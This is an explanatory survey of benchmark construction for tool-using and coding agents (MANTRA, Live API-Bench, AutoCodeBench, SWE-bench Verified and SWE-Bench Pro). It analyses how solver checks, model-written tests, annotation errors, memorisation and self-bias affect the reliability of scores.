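The solver, Z3, works on *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT). A logical formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. "Modulo theories" means that the formula can involve numbers and other kinds of data, and the solver applies their rules. If the formula requires a whole number greater than 3 and less than 5, the solver returns 4. If the number must be greater than 3 and less than 4, it proves that none exists.

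Anand and colleagues give an example from a purchasing manual. The monitor is in stock, so the agent should check the inventory and then assign a warehouse worker, called a picker, to fetch it. The formal model included this rule:

for every step i: if callᵢ = assign_warehouse_picker, then inventory_checkedᵢ = true

The first version of the checks required both calls but did not specify their order. Z3 searched for a sequence that passed the checks and broke the rule, and it found one:

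```
step 0: assign_warehouse_picker
step 1: check_inventory
```

Both calls occur, so the checks accept the sequence. But at step 0 nobody has checked the inventory, so the rule is broken. The repair added a check on the order:

for some steps i < j: callᵢ = check_inventory and callⱼ = assign_warehouse_picker

This rejects the sequence that Z3 found, but it is weaker than the rule. It requires only that one inventory check come before one assignment, so an agent could assign a picker, check the inventory, assign a picker again and still pass. Another round of the search could expose this gap. MANTRA also has a stricter kind of check that would require the agent to check the inventory before every assignment.

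The solver also searches for sequences that the formal model allows but a single check rejects, which can reveal checks that are too strict. Both searches cover sequences of up to 16 calls, so they would miss a disagreement that appears only in longer sequences.

### What the solver can't check

The researchers generated 703 tasks in six domains. Three were customer service domains from τ²-Bench, and the others were company purchasing, airline cabin safety and treating patients in a video game. The manuals ranged from 566 to 16,644 words.

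| Stage | Tasks remaining |
|---|---|
| Generated | 703 |
| Passed the search for missing rules | 373 |
| Also passed the search for excessive checks | 297 |
| Kept after human inspection | 285 |

The pipeline thus discarded about 58% of the tasks before anyone inspected them. A language model can easily write replacements, but if complicated or ambiguous rules are harder to translate consistently, the surviving tasks will contain fewer such rules.

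The solver can prove that two translations disagree within the limit of 16 calls, but not that either one agrees with the manual. Anand and colleagues inspected the tasks that passed and found none in which the language model had invented the same rule in both translations, but they did find other faults that the solver had missed. One task required the agent to give a diabetic patient cookies, because MANTRA had not sampled another section of the manual that listed more foods that would have worked, such as yogurt and cake. Some airline tasks required city names where the booking tool expected airport codes. The researchers repaired or removed the faulty tasks they found.

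The checks also don't cover what the agent tells the user. In one airline task, the agent has to say which payment methods a customer has saved, but the only check is that it looks up the right customer's details. An agent could do that, give the customer the wrong list and still pass.

### How models failed to follow the manuals

Anand and colleagues tested six models, mostly small and none at the frontier, with five attempts per task. In the retail domain, GPT-5.4 mini's compliance was low and inconsistent. It passed 35.4% of its attempts, and it passed 54.4% of the tasks at least once but only 24.6% all five times.

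Of the failed checks, 58% failed because the agent never made a required call. Another 18% were ordering checks that failed because one of the calls they referred to was missing. Forbidden calls accounted for 20%, and calls made in the wrong order for only 2%. The missing calls were mostly lookups, such as checking an order's details before changing it.

One retail task asks the agent to swap an item in an order that can no longer be changed. Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, passed all five times by looking up the customer, order and products and then changing nothing. Two weaker models looked up the order and immediately tried to change it, and both failed every time.

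Grading the sequence of calls can expose this kind of carelessness, but it can also fail an agent that handles the request correctly, just for skipping a lookup the manual doesn't require. State comparison avoids this risk. Since 58% of failed checks are in this category, even a modest share of unnecessary requirements would noticeably lower the scores.

### From database questions to tool calls

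Live API-Bench takes its questions from BIRD, a large collection of questions that people wrote about real databases. Each question has a matching query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. BIRD was designed to test whether models could write the SQL themselves.

Elder and colleagues converted questions about 11 databases into tool-use tasks with three kinds of interface. In this simplified example, someone wants to know which magnet schools had more than 500 students take a test. The SQL query is

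```sql
SELECT school FROM schools
WHERE magnet = 1 AND test_takers > 500
```

The same question could become any of the following tasks:

| Interface | Calls that answer the question |
|---|---|
| SLOT: a few general functions | `filter_data` with "magnet", "equal to" and 1; `filter_data` with "test takers", "greater than" and 500; `retrieve_data` with "school" |
| SEL: many specific functions | `select_data_equal_to` with "magnet" and 1; `select_data_greater_than` with "test takers" and 500; `get_school` |
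| REST: a function for each question | `get_magnet_schools` with 500 |

For SLOT and SEL, a program splits the query into parts and maps each part to a function. For REST, the language model Mistral-Large writes the function's code. Elder and colleagues ran the converted version of every task and kept only the tasks whose result matched the original query's result.

This gives each task a human question and an exact answer from real data, but it limits coverage. BIRD's queries only read data, so no task tests whether a model can safely change a record. The researchers also left out queries that contain other queries, conditional expressions or complicated combinations of conditions, because these are hard to convert into a clear series of calls.

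The table gives the best scores in 2025. Models in the "direct" column wrote all their calls without seeing any results, while the agents made one call at a time and could react to each result.

| Interface | Functions available per question | Average calls needed | Best direct score | Best agent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT | 7 | 2.7 | 7% | 15% |
| SEL | 49 | 2.9 | 16% | 17% |
| REST | 125 | 1 | 47% | 50% |

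The interface made a large difference, even though the three sets drew on the same databases. Some direct failures had little to do with understanding the question. On SLOT, most came from output in the wrong format.

Newer models score much higher. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) extended the same method to 62 domains and more than 8,000 functions. On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 50% on SLOT, 51% on SEL and 70% on the REST-style tasks. The larger benchmark has different questions and a different grader, so the newer model may account for only part of the improvement.

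### Inherited errors

The test for keeping a task ensures that the conversion is faithful to the SQL query, but the query itself may be wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 498 questions from BIRD's development set, which Live API-Bench also uses. They found errors in 52.8%, including ambiguous questions and queries that didn't match what was asked.

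One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its query also counts kindergarten. If a REST-style function reproduced that query, a model that called the function correctly would pass with a wrong answer.

Such errors can change which system appears to be best. Jin and colleagues took a random sample of 100 questions from the development set, corrected the errors they found, and tested 16 SQL-writing systems on both versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The rank correlation between the old results and the corrected ones was only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

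The error rate in Live API-Bench itself is unknown. The benchmark left out some of the most complicated queries, which may have removed a disproportionate share of the faulty ones. Still, human authorship and an exact match with the original result are not enough to make an answer key reliable.

### Do the scores predict realistic performance?

Of the three benchmarks, FuncBenchGen has the most certain answers but the least realistic functions. Maekawa and colleagues argue that real requests have the same structure as its tasks. For example, to book a taxi after a sightseeing tour, an agent must find the hotel, then nearby tours, then one with places available, before it knows when and where to send the taxi. But the names of real booking functions would help the agent work out that order, which FuncBenchGen's random names don't do.

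An experiment in Live API-Bench suggests that function and argument names matter a lot. When Elder and colleagues replaced them with meaningless ones, agents' scores fell to nearly zero on SLOT and SEL, but by only about 3% on REST, where each function had a detailed description. A low FuncBenchGen score may therefore partly reflect the lack of clues that real tools usually provide.

None of the three original papers tests whether models that do well on its tasks also do well on realistic ones, and direct evidence from elsewhere is hard to find. *SynAE* (2026) proposes ways to measure the quality of synthetic tests for tool-calling agents. It notes that earlier evaluations of synthetic benchmarks, including tests of whether they preserve model rankings, mainly covered standard language tasks. Expert audits like the one by Vaghasiya and colleagues instead check whether a benchmark grades its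 own tasks correctly.

In the results from Naik and colleagues, model rankings don't carry over reliably even between two ways of reaching similar data, so there is little reason to assume that they would carry over from artificial functions to real ones. Across the ten models with scores on all three interfaces, the rank correlation is 0.79 between SLOT and SEL but only 0.26 between SLOT and the REST-style tasks. Qwen3.5-397B came second on SLOT and last on the REST-style tasks. Seven of the ten models scored within four points of each other on the REST-style tasks, so some of the differences in ranking could be due to chance.

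The effect of depth has better support. In the same study, accuracy fell by more than half for every model except GPT-5.5 as questions required longer chains of dependent calls. These tasks used meaningful function names and real data, although a language model had made the longer questions by combining simpler ones. Generated puzzles may therefore be more useful for learning what makes tool use difficult than for choosing which model to deploy.

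## AutoCodeBench: problems and tests written by a language model

Most of the generators described so far depend on material that people prepared, such as a state machine, a manual or a set of database questions. AutoCodeBench needs only existing code. A language model writes the solution, the test inputs and the problem, and other models help decide which problems to keep. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method at the Chinese company Tencent to make the 3,920 problems in *AutoCodeBench*, which cover 20 programming languages.

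*CodeBenchGen* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used GPT-4 to turn existing code into tasks, starting with 4,079 pieces of code from GitHub. GPT-4 rewrote each one to run without outside files or services, wrote at least three tests for it, and debugged the result for up to three rounds. This produced 1,931 usable tasks from 367 software projects, compared with 12 projects in SWE-bench. *CodeBenchGen* could draw on more projects because the original code didn't need to come with tests. But GPT-4 could change both the code and the tests while debugging, so a final pass showed only that the two agreed.

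### The pipeline in order

AutoCodeBench also uses program-first construction, but a language model writes the program.

1. The starting code comes from Stack-Edu, a collection of educational code from public GitHub projects.
2. DeepSeek-V3 turns each piece into a self-contained solution with explanatory comments. It makes trivial code harder and tangled code simpler. It also writes a few test inputs for demonstration and at least seven for grading, including edge cases.
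3. A sandbox runs the solution on these inputs and records the outputs. DeepSeek-V3 combines the inputs and outputs into tests, and the sandbox confirms that the solution passes them.
4. DeepSeek-V3 reads the solution and the tests and writes the problem. The text must name the programming language and every function or class that the tests use, define the input and output formats, and include the demonstration tests as examples. It must not hint at the solution.
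5. Three filters then remove problems that are too easy, faulty or too similar in kind to the rest.

The sandbox supplies the outputs because language models often get them wrong on difficult problems. EvalPlus computed its expected outputs the same way, but from solutions that people had written and corrected.

To filter by difficulty, the pipeline runs a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, ten times on each problem and discards any problem the model solves every time. This removes 25.1% of the Python problems. DeepSeek-R1 then acts as the critic, checking whether each problem matches its tests. To keep the problems diverse, DeepSeek-V3 sorts the remaining ones by subject, and the pipeline draws from each subject in turn.

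Only the problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell went through all these steps directly. For the other 14 languages, a model translated unused problems, for instance from Python to Elixir or from Java to Kotlin, and the filters then ran on the translations. Each language ended up with 184 to 200 problems.

The problems have an average of 9.6 tests each, about as many as in the original HumanEval, whose tests missed many wrong answers.

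### How a bug becomes the expected answer

The following example is invented. Suppose the starting code comes from a website that splits its search results into pages, and the model turns it into this solution:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    # Number of pages needed to show all the items
    return items // per_page + 1
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down, so the function gives the right answer when the last page is partly full. When the items fill the last page exactly, it counts one page too many. The sandbox runs the function on four inputs:

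| Call | Pages needed | Output recorded as correct |
|---|---|---|
| `page_count(7, 3)` | 3 | 3 |
| `page_count(10, 4)` | 3 | 3 |
| `page_count(9, 3)` | 3 | 4 |
| `page_count(1, 1)` | 1 | 2 |

The hidden tests now require nine items at three per page to take up four pages, and the solution passes them because it generated the expected outputs.

The damage depends on how the model describes the program. If the problem asks for "the quotient, rounded down, plus one", the tests are right and the task is just odd. But the instructions require plain language without hints, and the comment in the code gives the intended purpose, so the model will probably ask for the number of pages needed to show all the items. If the first two calls serve as the examples, nothing in the text reveals the mistake.

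A correct solution to this problem will fail, while one that repeats DeepSeek-V3's mistake will pass. The difficulty filter doesn't remove the problem, because if DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite writes ten correct programs, all ten fail and the benchmark classifies the problem as hard.

The difficulty filter tends to increase the share of faulty problems, because it removes problems that a model passes ten times in a row, and a model will rarely do that on a faulty problem. If 10 of 100 problems are faulty and the filter removes 25 sound ones, the faulty share rises from 10% to about 13% (10 of 75).

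### What the critic has to catch

To reject the page problem, the critic must work out from the description that nine items need three pages and notice that the test expects four. On a harder problem, it might have to solve the whole task without running any code. Models make mistakes at this kind of work, which is why the pipeline uses a sandbox for the outputs. The critic is therefore likely to be least reliable on the hardest problems, which are the ones the benchmark is meant to provide.

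The critic's prompt lists mismatched names, random results, tests of the wrong function, rounding, hidden errors, tests that cannot run, requirements missing from the problem and "other issues" as faults to check for. It contains no explicit instruction to recompute the expected outputs. Most of the listed faults are visible from reading the problem and tests side by side, so the critic is probably better at finding a missing function name than a wrong expected output.

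Chou and colleagues measured the effect of the filters on a sample of 3,600 problems in the six directly generated languages.

| Model | Before filtering | After the difficulty filter | After the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

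Qwen's score rose from 17.1% to 22.0% after the critic's filtering, so the critic must have discarded at least about 22% of the problems it saw. That minimum assumes Qwen failed every discarded problem. The models failed most of the discarded problems, which fits the idea that many were faulty. However, scores would also have risen if the critic had rejected sound problems because they were too hard for it.

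### What the human check measured

Six professional annotators then judged problems in the six directly generated languages and found 87.6% of them valid. The figure ranged from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell. The most common fault was an incomplete description. For example, some tests called a function that the problem didn't name, and others required a particular message for an edge case it didn't mention. Chou and colleagues saw similar faults in BigCodeBench, which people had annotated.

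The true share of valid problems could well be lower than 87.6%. The annotators saw DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and verdict beside each problem, and the same model had already approved these problems as the critic, so an annotator who trusted it could easily miss the same errors. The annotators also assumed that the problem text was correct, and they accepted tests that left some edge cases unchecked. The 87.6% is therefore an estimate of how often the tests fit the text, and is only weak evidence of how many wrong programs the tests would accept. The annotators did not check any problems in the 14 translated languages, which make up about 71% of the benchmark.

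Xie and colleagues used a more demanding method for CodeBenchGen. They asked computer science graduate students to solve 64 of the tasks without help from AI, and the students solved 52 (81.3%). Solving a task forces a person to notice missing information that a reader might overlook. But the students solved only 34.4% of the tasks on the first attempt. They saw the test results after each attempt and could try again, so some may have learned from the tests what the instructions had left out.

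### How many failures could invalid problems explain?

In the same six languages, Claude Opus 4 had the best score, 44.6%. Chou and colleagues also calculated an upper bound of 66.9%, the share of problems that at least one of the tested models solved. (Their main results table implies 69.3% for these languages, which would change the following figures only slightly.)

| Result | Share of problems |
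|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 solved it | 44.6% |
| Claude failed, but another model solved it | 22.3% |
| No model solved it | 33.1% |

The annotators judged 12.4% of the problems invalid. If no model can pass an invalid problem, invalid problems make up 22% of Claude's failures (12.4 out of 55.4) and 37% of the problems that no model solved (12.4 out of 33.1), and Claude would score 50.9% on the valid problems alone. In Java, where models solved more, invalid problems could make up 59% of those that no model solved.

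If the annotators were right, these shares are upper limits, because a model can sometimes pass an invalid problem, for instance by guessing the missing function name. If they missed as many faults as they found, invalid problems could explain up to about 45% of Claude's failures.

Faults in the benchmark could hardly explain all of Claude's failures. About 40% of them were on problems that another model passed, so those problems were passable. The other model may have passed some of them by luck or by repeating a mistake in the reference solution, but probably not most. The benchmark was therefore hard for the models of 2025, even after a generous allowance for faults. The gap between the upper bound and 100% is much weaker evidence of difficulty.

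DeepSeek-V3's score on the whole benchmark rose from 48.1% to 59.7% after three rounds of revising its programs in response to error messages. Chou and colleagues take this as evidence that models can learn from feedback, but some of the gain may come from error messages that supplied a name or format missing from the problem description.

Comparisons between programming languages are even less reliable. Claude Opus 4 scored 40.3% in Python and 80.3% in Elixir, a much less common language, although the Elixir problems are translations of Python ones. Chou and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which is poor at rare languages and so failed to filter out easy problems in them. That can't explain the whole gap, because even if all the discarded Python problems were restored and Claude solved every one, its Python score would still be below 60%. Translation may also have favoured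 simpler or better-specified problems, since long or ambiguous ones are harder to translate.

### Later scores and revisions

The conference version, *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds newer models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 55.4% across all 20 languages and GPT-5 scored 53.5%, compared with 52.4% for Claude Opus 4 in the original paper. The upper bound rose less, from 74.8% to 75.3%. Faults in many of the remaining problems could explain this, though a few additional models are weak evidence. The new version acknowledges that the pipeline cannot fully guarantee the quality of the problems or the completeness of the tests.

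AutoCodeBench-Lite avoids most of the impossible problems by leaving out any that fewer than two models solved. But this rule also removes sound problems that only one model could solve, so it would understate the lead of a model far ahead of the others. The Lite version has 1,586 problems, and Claude Opus 4 scored 64.5% on it.

Tencent later released *AutoCodeBench-V2*, a set of 1,000 problems that it revised repeatedly using leading proprietary models and the sandbox. On 17 February 2026 it fixed several bugs in this version, and every model's score improved. Bugs that remained after the revisions had therefore caused some of the earlier failures.

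The pipeline can also produce training data. Chou and colleagues generated about 37,000 more problems and trained two Qwen models on them. The smaller model's score rose from 22.5% to 28.9% on AutoCodeBench but fell from 18.3% to 17.7% on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems. The smaller model also gained about six points on two other multilingual benchmarks, so it had probably improved at using different languages, not just at solving this pipeline's problems. The larger model improved on all of these benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise a model's AutoCodeBench score without training on the published problems, and the gain might not carry over to other kinds of coding.

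### Does the benchmark favour DeepSeek?

DeepSeek models wrote and filtered the problems, which may give these models an advantage. Chou and colleagues used only DeepSeek models to confine any such bias to one family. Version 2 lacks this safeguard because several leading models revised its problems.

In the original results, DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.2% and DeepSeek-V3 48.1%, both below Claude Opus 4. The filters did not consistently help DeepSeek's models. In the sample of 3,600 problems, DeepSeek-V3 fell from third place to fourth after the difficulty filter, and the critic raised all five models' scores by similar proportions. Chou and colleagues conclude that there may be a bias towards DeepSeek but that its effect is minimal.

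Their experiment can't establish that. DeepSeek-V3 had already written all the problems and solutions before the first measurement, so any advantage from writing them would appear in every column of the table. To detect it, researchers would need to compare these scores with scores on problems from another source.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, made such a comparison for mathematics and language understanding. Seven models each generated a benchmark, and all seven took every test. The researchers divided each model's score by the average score on the same test, which corrects for differences in difficulty. They defined self-bias as

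self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on a human-made benchmark

For example, a model that scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the average score is 60%, has a relative score of 1.10. If it scores average on the human-made benchmark, its self-bias is 0.10. The average self-bias of the seven models was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Yuan and colleagues then isolated three possible causes. They measured the effect of wrong answers by having each model write a new answer key for the human questions, and the effect of style by having each model reword those questions. They measured the effect of subject matter by keeping the model's questions but having another model, o3-mini, reword and answer them in place of a person.

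| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The effects overlap, so their sum is larger than the total bias. Errors in the answer key matter most, because a model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the grader then marks it correct.

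The remedy was to combine several generators. Their topic lists were pooled, the models reworded one another's questions, and their answers were compared. The final benchmark drew more heavily on the generators that seemed least biased. Averaged over all settings, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. In mathematics, correcting individual questions reduced the bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Most of the improvement came from mixing the benchmarks, which dilutes each model's influence but leaves many wrong answers uncorrected.

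*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and ETH Zurich, mainly concerns translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated the texts into English. In one condition, the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, and in another, an independent scoring program did.

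The researchers measured bias as a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means the model ranked better on its own benchmark.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts and judged the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |
| Only wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

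When the models also judged, each one ranked itself first on average. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias from only writing the texts to repetition, which makes a text easier to translate for the model that wrote it. Keeping only the most varied texts reduced this bias, and it was close to zero when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara.

### How far these results carry over to code

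Execution-based grading removes the judge, which caused most of Claude's bias in the translation study. A program passes AutoCodeBench's tests or fails them, whichever model wrote it. (The critic judges problems, not the answers of the models under test.)

The choice of problems and the writing style could still favour DeepSeek, but probably not by much. The problem texts are in English, and Xu and colleagues found little bias from writing alone in that language. The problems also start from varied code by many programmers, and the tested models never see DeepSeek's solutions.

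Shared mistakes are a more serious concern. They were the largest source of bias in the *SILENCER* experiments, but the translation study could not measure them because it had no answer keys. Running a program prevents calculation errors but does not correct mistakes in the program's logic. In the page example, DeepSeek-V3 would gain an advantage whenever it repeated its mistake, and any other model that solved the problem correctly would lose a point. Neither study included coding tasks, so it is unknown how often this happens in code.

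Even a modest bias could change the rankings. If the bias Yuan and colleagues found also applied to code, it would amount to about two to four points on a benchmark where the average score was 40%. In the original AutoCodeBench results, the top seven models in reasoning mode, including DeepSeek-R1, were within four points of one another. A direct test would be to run the same pipeline on the same starting code, with another company's model writing the problems and tests, and see whether DeepSeek's models did worse relative to the others.

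## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: what expert review caught and missed

AutoCodeBench's tests can inherit a language model's mistakes. In SWE-bench, people supplied everything that affects the grade. Users reported the problems, and developers fixed them and wrote the tests. Experts then reviewed many of the tasks, but later audits found faults in a large share of them.

### How a resolved issue becomes a task

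An issue is a bug report or feature request on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. A developer who addresses it submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, often with new tests. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and filtered them automatically.

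1. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.
2. They ran the new tests before and after applying the fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks that caused installation or runtime errors.

This left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the issue text and the code as it was before the fix, and must produce a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests, all of which must pass.

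| Group | Before the developers' fix | After it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass | Fail | Pass | Show that the patch resolves the issue |
| Pass-to-pass | Pass | Pass | Show that the patch broke nothing else |

Grading fixes with tests works well when the tests check the behavior described in the issue. In one task from SymPy, an algebra library, a user reported that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashed. The fail-to-pass test makes the same call and checks that it returns the right expression, so any real fix will pass.

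The filter checks that the tests reject the unfixed code and accept the developers' own fix, but it doesn't try them on any other solution. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The developers wrote these tests to confirm a change they had already discussed among themselves, and had no reason to allow for an outsider solving the problem differently.

### The 2024 screening

The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By August 2024, the best agents solved 20%, and OpenAI suspected that some of the remaining tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user asks why a setting called `copy` has no effect. To pass, a patch must produce a warning that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a discussion the model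 can't see.

OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either measure.

| Result | Share of the 1,699 tasks |
|---|---|
| Description too vague | 38.3% |
| Tests may reject valid solutions | 61.1% |
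| Removed for any reason | 68.3% |

About 539 tasks passed the screening, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. The remaining tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed many impossible tasks.

OpenAI paid for this work because it used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's process for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model that can do software engineering alone may also be able to do other tasks with little human help, so the framework treated this skill as a key part of its "medium" risk level for autonomy. If tests reject correct work, the company could underestimate a model and release it with too few safeguards. Memorised answers and weak tests make a model look more capable than it is.

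Such errors can come from the software that connects a model to the code, as well as from grading. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on that software.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. A further team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results as percentages, which imply these counts:

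| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require one particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check behaviour the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

The example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Part of pylint draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that give a variable's type. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. Their test file contains this line:

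```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. If a model gives its function another name or puts the same logic somewhere else, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run, even if the diagrams are correct.

The example of a wide test involves SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` missed the solution x = 0, which works because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17. A model could fix this by checking whether p divides a and, if so, adding 0 to the results.

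But the developers' pull request resolved three issues at once. Among other changes, it made the function work when p is not a prime number. For example, x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15 if x is 1, 4, 11 or 14. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description includes only the one about zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

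### How much of the benchmark is faulty?

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not look at the other 362. OpenAI chose the 138 audited tasks because o3 kept failing them, and a test that rejects correct solutions is one of the main reasons a strong model would keep failing. The audit found faults in 59.4% of these tasks, but that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, where it would imply 297 faulty tasks.

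In a later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and decide whether a reasonable correct fix could fail. They counted a task as too strict only if both models decided that one could. This method flagged 89% of tasks already known to be faulty and 4% of those known to be sound. It then flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%). The rate was 85% among tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved and 5% among tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved.

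If the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% on the benchmark's 500 tasks. Latent Space, which interviewed OpenAI's researchers about the audit, reports that SWE-bench's creators put the practical ceiling at 87–95%. Claude Fable 5's reported score of 95% leaves at most 25 failures, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks.

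### Passing by memory

A model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. The code, issues and fixes in SWE-bench are public, and many companies train on such material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every Verified task. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Google's model did so when given only the task's ID.

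Memorisation matters most on faulty tasks. One Django task has tests that require a new parameter named `edit_only`, although the description doesn't clearly ask for it. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Strict tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so each problem partly hides the other's effect.

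OpenAI didn't estimate how many tasks the models remembered, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, without giving it the code, and experts noted when it produced details it had not yet received. Every model they tested did so on more than 65% of the Verified tasks and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

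*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models identified file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark. The 76% probably includes some good guesses, because anyone who knows Django well can often tell which file a bug is in.

The researchers also disguised the code to see whether scores would fall. They renamed classes and files (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered functions, and reworded the issues and some of the code, but kept the bug and its tests. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, so they had not simply made the work harder. But they also remove the benefit of knowing a famous library, which helps human programmers too, so the drop doesn't measure memorised answers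 alone.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are secret, and 276 come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines in one or two files.

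Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid two problems with the older benchmark. To limit contamination, they drew the public tasks from projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on the code. To prevent unfair failures, people rewrote the task descriptions, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions and classes that the tests use. In the pylint task, those names would have included `get_annotation`.

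GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to tests that reject valid solutions because they check for details the model wasn't given. Some of the difference may also reflect real difficulty, since a programmer without a list of requirements has more planning to do.

### The July 2026 audit

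OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. An automated filter had examined the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
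| AI agents that could run the code, followed by a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI summarises this as about 30%. The reviewers did not examine the other 445 tasks, so any faults the filter missed would add to the total.

The audit sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't give. In February, OpenAI had called these tests narrow.
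- Underspecified prompts leave out something that the tests check and that a model can't reasonably infer. This was OpenAI's new name for wide tests. The change makes sense because the mismatch in the SymPy task, for example, could be repaired from either side, by removing tests or by adding the two missing issues to the description.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
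- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

One misleading prompt comes from Open Library, a catalogue of books. The model must convert table-of-contents entries to text, and the prompt specifies the format down to the character. Its example begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail. The incorrect detail probably came from material that people had added to make the grading fairer.

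Soon after OpenAI's February recommendation, an independent reviewer used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen public tasks and warned against the switch. The reviewer often found tests that were too lenient. One task from the forum software NodeBB requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply one. The reviewer also found that the added requirements often went far beyond what the tests check.

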